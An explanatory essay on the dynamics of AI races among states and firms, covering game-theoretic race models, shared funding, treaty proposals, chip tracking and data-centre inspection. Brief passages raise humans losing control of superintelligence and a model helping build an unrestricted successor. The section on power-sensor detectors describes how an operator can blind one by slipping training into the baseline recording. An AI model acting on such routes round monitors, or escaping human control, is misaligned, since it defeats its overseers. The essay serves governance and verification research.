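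A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. It gets 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cut therefore gains the team εse/μ. It also costs the team ε/n, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team is the winner. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals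 the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose there are two teams and μ is 0.5, so dropping all precautions is worth twice as much as the largest possible difference in capability. If enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity is 0.25, both choose full safety and there is no disaster.

Each high-enmity team can expect a payoff of only 0.125 by its own standards, but both would get 0.5 if they took full precautions. Neither can get there alone, because a team that took full precautions would always lose to one that kept its precautions at 0.25. The sceptic's premise therefore holds at high enmity, but rivals that can tolerate losing have little reason to reduce their precautions. The premise also fails if capability matters enough. With a μ of 2 or more, even two teams with maximum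 enmity take full precautions, since they would gain too little by cutting them.

### The number of teams and what they know

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same μ, the chance of disaster is 50% for two uninformed teams and 80% for five. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and they are less likely to win against many others.

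Their more surprising finding is that knowledge adds to the danger. Putting two teams and a μ of 0.5 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 42% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To stay ahead of a close rival, the leader cuts precautions it could keep with a larger lead.

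Later models support the finding about the number of competitors more than the one about knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They go too fast because each considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. If every new company adds a fixed amount of danger, the companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

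Gan took the level of danger behind these percentages from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at an assumed speed. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between policies is more informative. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous stage in 18 months, while a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost.

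In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about rivals that can watch each other. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety measures improve at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of those measures. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is not stable, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. In between, either outcome is stable, so what each firm expects of the other can determine which one occurs. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the US and China.

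This directly challenges the premise, because self-interested rivals can hold back without being forced. But both firms in the model know how dangerous the technology is, while governments disagree about the danger. A government that thinks the danger is low will behave like a firm in the low-danger case.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 finding seems to contradict this because the teams in that model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so knowledge only helps them judge how much risk to take. Governments compete for years and can respond, so the newer result is probably the better guide, except perhaps in a short final sprint.

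### Owning part of a rival's gain

A small extension of the 2013 model can illustrate how much shared funding might reduce the danger. The extension is not part of the published model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each of two states owns a share q of whatever the other gains by winning. A state values a gain at its full worth if it holds the gain itself, and at 1 − e times its worth if its rival does. The winner then gets 1 − qe and the loser gets 1 − e + qe. Only the ratio between these payoffs affects how much safety the states choose, so the original formula still works with a lower, effective enmity:

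e* = e(1 − 2q)/(1 − qe).

With an original enmity of 1 and a μ of 0.5, the results are:

| Share each state owns in the other's gain | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 67% |
| One third | 0.5 | 50% |

Small shareholdings hardly matter. MGX's stake in Anthropic may be only a few per cent, and the leading American developers have several competitors. One-way ownership also helps less than mutual ownership. If one state owns 20% of the other's gain and the other owns nothing, the chance of disaster falls only to about 71%.

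*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies a similar change to a race between companies. Under a windfall clause, the winner donates an agreed part of any enormous profits to good causes. If companies pledge half their profits and value the causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls by half. Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by joining, especially when the race was dangerous, and would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead. But they concede that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to make it pay.

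France held on to Iran's loan for years without any overwhelming advantage over Iran, and a state that had won the race could refuse to pay a foreign shareholder even more easily. A shareholding also pays only money, while much of what a state fears from a rival's victory is military. If money accounts for half of the prize, a 20% share of the rival's profits is worth only 10% of the prize, and the chance of disaster in the example is 72% instead of 67%.

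The states most hostile to each other have the greatest need for shared ownership of their AI industries, but they are also the least likely to arrange it. American officials screen foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals has fallen sharply.

Sharing the research itself could do more. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every advance slow to the pace a common rule would set, because nobody can get ahead and each company bears all the danger its own work adds. But Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some work private. A jointly funded laboratory would have the same weakness if its members also ran secret projects at home.

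### Speed, information and withdrawal

An investor's money also speeds up the developer. Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends partly on which developer receives the money. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of its rival chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.4. Funding the leader may therefore lead it to choose more safety, while giving the same money to the second team makes the race closer. But the model leaves out war, and a rival that sees the leader pulling away may become more afraid. A faster race also leaves less time for safety research, and gaining that time is the main reason delay is valuable in Gan's model.

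Funding can also give the investor information. A state with technical access to a developer may learn how close a breakthrough is, and could use this to reassure itself, time its own efforts or warn another government. In the models, this knowledge seems most useful when the rivals can still respond by slowing down together. Ordinary shareholders in a listed company learn much less, so a purely financial stake removes most of the risk of leaks but also most of the reassurance.

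If relations worsen, the investor may also sell its shares or cancel future payments, or the host government may freeze the investor's assets. Either would reduce the states' shared interest just when they needed it most. Both sides know this, so the investment is less reassuring from the start. Keeping the money in place by force doesn't solve the problem, because the money can become another source of conflict, as Iran's loan did.

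### Shutting a funder out

Excluding a funder removes one way for technology to leak, but it may also create a competitor. With two uninformed teams at an enmity of 0.5 and a third state that only invests, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% if the third state is excluded and builds a project as good as the others.

A newcomer is much less dangerous if it is weak. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so a distant third has no effect. China became a competitor after being shut out of past projects, but Turkey so far has not. A state that cannot compete alone may still fund a rival. If the United Arab Emirates lost access to American AI, it could offer capital, energy and data centres to Chinese developers, which would narrow the American lead.

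Letting the Emirates take part on strict conditions is therefore probably safer for the US than excluding them, if the conditions work. G42's agreement to give up Chinese equipment shows that offering access can win cooperation. The argument is weaker for China, which is already a competitor, so excluding it from American research and chips does not add another one to the race. Exclusion may still increase enmity and push China to take more risks.

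A little experimental evidence supports the last of these effects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in a short, simplified race affected how safely it developed. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and unsafe choices in the game put only the player's own project at risk, so the finding is weak support for any claim about governments.

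### How a leading state might reassure its rivals

A state that pulls ahead in AI also has a reason to limit itself. Patell and Guest worry that an adversary might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring AI strong enough to threaten the adversary's survival. They argue that the US should consider promising, for its own safety, not to use AI to make such a threat. The US made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes gave up some ability to win a nuclear war by designing its forces to keep the peace.

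A promise of this kind is believable only if the government making it would lose enough by breaking it. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain V by using its AI to dominate a rival, and would lose m by breaking its word. It gains V − m if it breaks the promise and nothing if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only when m is at least as large as V. Now suppose it gives up m in advance, whatever it does later. It ends up with V − m if it dominates its rival and −m if it doesn't, so the loss has no effect on its choice. An aggressive government would accept the loss to avoid an attack, then dominate its rival later.

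Damage to a country's reputation does depend on whether it keeps its word, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant country may no longer need anyone's goodwill. They therefore propose combining several measures:

- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep talking to rivals.
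- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave.
- Congress could get a larger say over first strikes and covert action, and more information about secret weapons programmes.

The measures for Congress rely on divided power, as did the reforms that made the English crown's promises to lenders more believable. They might backfire, since new rules for AI weapons could make such weapons seem close.

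Trained refusals are unreliable, and the technical measures have other weaknesses too. A rival would need to know that there was no secret model without these limits. Even a model that refused to help dominate another country might help build a successor that didn't refuse, or make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

Patell and Guest also describe three more drastic ideas, which they expect the US to reject today. The US could place large numbers of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it broke its promise. But a much stronger US might take the chips back. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. Both need sensors that neither side can fool, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

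Foreign co-funding could make the plan to place chips abroad more practical, because investor states already want data centres on their territory. The American chips in Abu Dhabi are a partial example, since the local government could in principle seize them. But they would reassure China only if China believed the Emirates would act against the US on its behalf. Chips in a neutral country would reassure China more, though the US would be less willing to send its best chips there.

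### Three dangers of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the US should avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because the US might lose, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. If humans lost control, it would hardly matter which country had built it.

The danger of war comes mostly from uncertainty. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. Even a mistaken fear could make the state quicker to strike in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues admit that there are reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction,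 sabotage might not stop a large AI programme, and both the US and China have nuclear weapons. They think an attack is more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly.

The best argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the US should stay well ahead so that it could slow down at the critical moment. The 2013 model partly supports his argument, because a leader with a large lead chooses more safety. But Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the US could use its lead, and that an American government might not use the lead for safety at all. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

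One proposal is for the US to share its AI safety research with rivals. No country gains if its rival loses control of an AI, and there is a precedent in the US giving the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing requires less trust than a limit on development, because sharing a safety method is useful even if the other side gives nothing back. But some methods for making AI obey its users also make it more useful to an army.

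### Whether the US and China are racing

All this assumes that there is a race, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because its leaders do not state that goal in public and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies have promoted this story in their lobbying, and they benefit when politicians fear that regulation would help China.

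China's treatment of Nvidia's chips is better evidence of its plans than its public silence, because the government keeps many of its plans secret. If Beijing expected the first country with superintelligence to win everything, it probably wouldn't have kept so many H200s out of the country. Keeping them out makes more sense if it expects a long competition and wants Chinese companies to learn to do without American suppliers. Washington's approval of those sales also fits poorly with an all-out race.

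In a long competition, the country in second place can still have a strong economy and a secure army, so it has less reason to cut corners than the teams in the 2013 model. But this could change without either government wanting it to. If the United States spends and plans as though China were racing, China may decide it has to race, and American officials would then take its response as proof they were right.

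## Agreements between states and how they could be enforced

No court or police force has authority over the United States and China, but each can enforce an agreement by punishing the other for cheating, for example by withdrawing concessions, imposing sanctions or resuming its own programme. To do so, it has to discover the cheating early enough to respond.

### What inspectors learn

States rarely agree to limit their arms, although most would save money if they did. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned weapons can also show an enemy how to attack the base. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

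In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions. This is harder if cheating could succeed quickly or bring large gains, or if the inspected state keeps other secrets in the same places. If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspection could be as thorough as they needed.

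In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq obstructed them because it expected the US to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, but the naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which spies could count. These cases show that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but not how often it is the main obstacle, since Iraq and the US had many other reasons to distrust each other.

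### Where AI fits

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to find out which ones states can limit. It considers how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about other military and business activities when the technology is widely used.

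Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but it has few other uses, so inspecting it reveals little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but did not mention any wider danger to the country's defence. Drones, cyber weapons and space technology have both problems, and states have agreed almost no limits on them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place AI in it.

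That seems right for AI models but too pessimistic for the hardware. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a visible industrial site that uses a lot of power and relies on a few suppliers. But the same cluster may work for scientists, businesses and spies. Records that prove a training run stayed below a limit could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Better technology does not necessarily help, because it can make inspectors better spies, a problem *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines for arms control in general. AI could extract secrets from records that looked harmless when the inspected state handed them over.

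Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the systems collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they can accept, which is a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

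### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a weapons plant but could not prove it. Meselson and colleagues confirmed the leak only in 1994, when *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*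 showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

The best information came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who also defected, later wrote that he had believed the US was cheating too until he toured its abandoned facilities in December 1991. The lack of inspections had therefore helped the Soviet Union cheat and helped its officials believe that cheating was normal.

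Inspections might not have been enough, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts had cleaned up equipment and restricted what the visitors could see. A later plan for reciprocal visits broke down over access to Russian military sites and Western companies. Negotiators then tried to add a verification system to the convention but failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and research on defences against germ weapons. Many states respected the standard it set, but the treaty had no reliable way to detect violations.

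Large-scale AI training is easier to spot than a fermenter, but running a finished model can be harder.

### Training and use

An agreement could limit the training of new models or the use of existing ones. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that training is much easier to restrict. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips in one cluster can run a copy. Serving millions of people takes many more, but a government planning a cyberattack doesn't need to do that.

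A limit on training also stops a dangerous model from being made. Once the model exists, a limit on use has to cover every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers save many copies during training. A state that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

A limit on training has weaknesses too. Newer models can often solve harder problems if they run for longer, so a state could gain abilities without another training run. The limit also would not affect surveillance or weapons that use models already in service. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in these cases states restrict harmful behaviour, such as attacks on certain targets, because others can observe its effects, although they can then respond only after the damage is done.

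### Registering and locating chips

A register would record who makes advanced chips, who buys them and where they go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the main firms in the chip supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. Registering new chips is feasible because few factories make them, but it is much harder to register chips that owners have already resold or smuggled.

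Location checks could help keep the register accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server would send a chip a message and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a built-in secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. The method can confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in.

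The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The technology is close to ready. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Under an international agreement, a joint agency could run the servers used for these checks and report missing chips to the member governments.

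The main objection to location checks is that they don't work on a chip its owner has disconnected. A failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't reveal where the chip is. Barnett proposes chips that stop working unless their location is verified. That would solve the problem, but whoever ran the checks could in effect shut down other countries' data centres. China is unlikely to accept the US having that power. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "back doors" in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied having built any.

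### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to know what the chips are doing. They could install cameras to make sure nobody removes or replaces the chips. They could also record fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves the building, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produced the same traffic. The fingerprints would not reveal the data itself, but the operator would have to disclose enough about its work for the check to be repeated.

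Some chips can produce a signed record of the program they ran without revealing the model or its data. This would suit a treaty well, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that it does not yet work across the many chips used to train a frontier model.

Electrical sensors require less cooperation from the operator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded about 23 hours of its activity. A detector that had learned only from examples of permitted work found all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use of a model, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, were about 97–98% accurate, but one caught only 43% of training that an operator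 had disguised in a way its examples didn't include.

The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a half-hour recording used to set the alarm level, the detector missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts its methods to fool the detector, as a government would. The detector also raises one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings.

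Human inspectors would therefore probably remain necessary. Rivals can agree to inspections, as the US and the Soviet Union did for nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But states might be less willing to open their most secret data centres than their missile silos, because a silo has only one purpose, while those data centres may do much of a country's intelligence work.

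### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most complete proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

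The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

The limit on cluster size would become less effective as training methods improve. Sixteen H100s training at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so after three years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely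 on whistleblowers, which might be manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Restricting this research would also seriously limit scientific freedom.

A council led by the US and China would govern the treaty, and each country could also use its own intelligence services to check the other. The members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and in extreme cases by disrupting the offender's AI project. This would probably work against a small country that depends on imported chips. If the US or China cheated, the other would have to respond on its own, much as it would without a treaty. The treaty would still help by making violations clearer and setting out the response in advance.

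Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They propose starting with openness and confidence-building, and adding restrictions later. The case for the full treaty depends on their view that superintelligence would probably be disastrous without a long halt. A government that thinks the danger is small, or that expects to benefit from winning, has little reason to sign.

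### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could start with covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

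Intelligence agencies would check compliance, and rival governments would enforce the agreement. The closest precedent for such enforcement is Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the US and Israel, which damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Stuxnet shows that sabotage can delay a program, but it was used against a state that had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

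It's hard to threaten the US or China with attack, because both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Governments would also have to agree roughly which projects were dangerous enough to attack. Too low a threshold could start a war over an ordinary data centre, while too high a threshold might delay an attack until the developer had already copied the finished model.

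Shared funding could make a threat to attack a data centre less believable, because the investor would be destroying property it partly owns. But a state that hosts its rival's chips could cut off their power instead of attacking.

### A joint project

States could instead fund and build advanced AI together in one international project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that member states run a single secure laboratory and forbid everyone else to develop comparable AI. Scientists from each member state would see the work for themselves, and the members would share the benefits.

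Rival states have worked together on scientific projects before. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and Russia stayed in after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But a state that helps fund a project can still lose its place in it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended most of its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, although Russian institutes had helped to build its equipment. Neither project produces anything as useful to an army, or as easy to copy, as a frontier model.

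A joint project would give its members something to lose, but each could take what it had learned and continue in secret at home. Preventing this would require the same chip registers and inspections as a treaty. The members would also have to decide who held the model's weights. The country that hosted the computers could seize the weights, and if every member had a copy, none could withhold the model from another. A project that shared only safety research would avoid much of this problem, though it would do less to stop a race.

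### What a stake can do

Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and lose 25 if caught. If the chance of detection is p, its expected loss from cheating is 25p. It has reason to comply only if 25p is more than 10, which means p must be above 40%. If it would also forfeit a stake worth 15 in a joint project when caught, the loss rises to 40, and a detection chance above 25% is enough.

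This matters because a state can accept only so much inspection. If inspectors could have a 30% chance of detecting a violation without exposing important secrets, the agreement would hold with the stake but fail without it. Shared funding may therefore allow an agreement with less intrusive inspection, which is probably its most useful contribution to enforcement.

The result depends on the gain staying small:

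| Gain from cheating | Detection chance needed without the stake | Detection chance needed with the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 30 | No chance is high enough | 75% |
| 50 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If a state believes AI will give it lasting dominance, the gain from breaking an agreement could outweigh any penalty. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce when neither side expects a small lead to be decisive.

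The calculation treats detection as a single event and assumes the penalty always follows. A secret project has to stay hidden for months. If the chance of detection is 5% each month and the months are independent, the chance over a year is about 46%, so a slow violation is riskier than a quick one. Other states also have to detect the project before the violator has finished and copied the model. They must then be willing to impose the penalty, even if it hurts their own companies.

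A state that holds another's stake may profit by falsely claiming a violation, and an honest state will not pay in if it fears this. A neutral institution could hold the money and independent judges could decide when to release it, but a superpower might ignore them.

### Where the talks stand

Formal diplomacy in December 2026 is far from any of these mechanisms. The United Nations talks concern autonomous weapons, mostly how armies use them. A group of government experts has discussed the subject since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026 on what an agreement might contain. The members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. A new protocol would bind only the states that joined, and it takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so none could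 be in force by December.

Most governments want stronger rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. The US joined the states voting against a similar resolution in 2025. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

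Support from the largest powers has also weakened at the summits on responsible military AI. The US and China both endorsed a general statement at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The US endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, neither signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did, according to Reuters. These statements are not legally binding and provide for no inspections, so even with full support, states would have needed further agreements to enforce any limits.

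The US and China have made a little more progress with each other, though neither of their two arrangements limits what a country may build. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls the talks simply an AI dialogue.

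A channel for warnings could still be useful. Daley thinks rivals may agree to warn each other about large training runs before they agree to limit them, because each can keep developing AI while reducing the danger of a surprise. He adds that this appeals less to a leading state that expects to keep its advantage. Governments could also test monitoring equipment together while they negotiate. Scientists from rival countries spent two decades developing the methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty adopted, though there may not be that much time with AI.

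### What could make later restraint impossible

Governments may one day want restrictions that they can no longer enforce. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI treaty, looks at how this could happen and which changes they could undo:

| Development | Why it makes restraint harder | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to unknown owners | Inspectors cannot find them all | With difficulty |
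| Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Each cluster stays below the size limit | With difficulty |
| Better methods cut the computing needed | Small, unmonitored clusters become enough | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| States refuse inspections | No rival can confirm that they comply | Yes, if their leaders change their minds |

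These developments make each other worse. Hidden chips are more dangerous when training needs fewer of them, and a model that could do AI research might speed up the search for better methods. Such a model would also weaken the treaty's limits on research, because inspectors can interview scientists but not every copy of the model. AI companies may grow rich enough to block restrictions, and people who rely on AI at work may also oppose the restrictions.

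Barnett finds no reliable way for governments to tell when they are about to lose the option. Estimates of how far better methods cut the need for computing each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, and developers can't accurately predict what a new model will be able to do. He therefore recommends cheap preparations now: tracking chips, developing monitors, making companies report their most capable systems and exchanging information with rivals. Even a government that doesn't accept MIRI's view of extinction could use these measures to slow AI development or enforce safety rules.

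His advice to keep chip production concentrated in a few places is harder to follow. Concentrated production is easier to inspect, but China wants its own chip industry so that the US cannot cut off its supply. An agreement that guaranteed China a supply of monitored chips might weaken that motive, though China would have to trust the US not to stop deliveries in a crisis.
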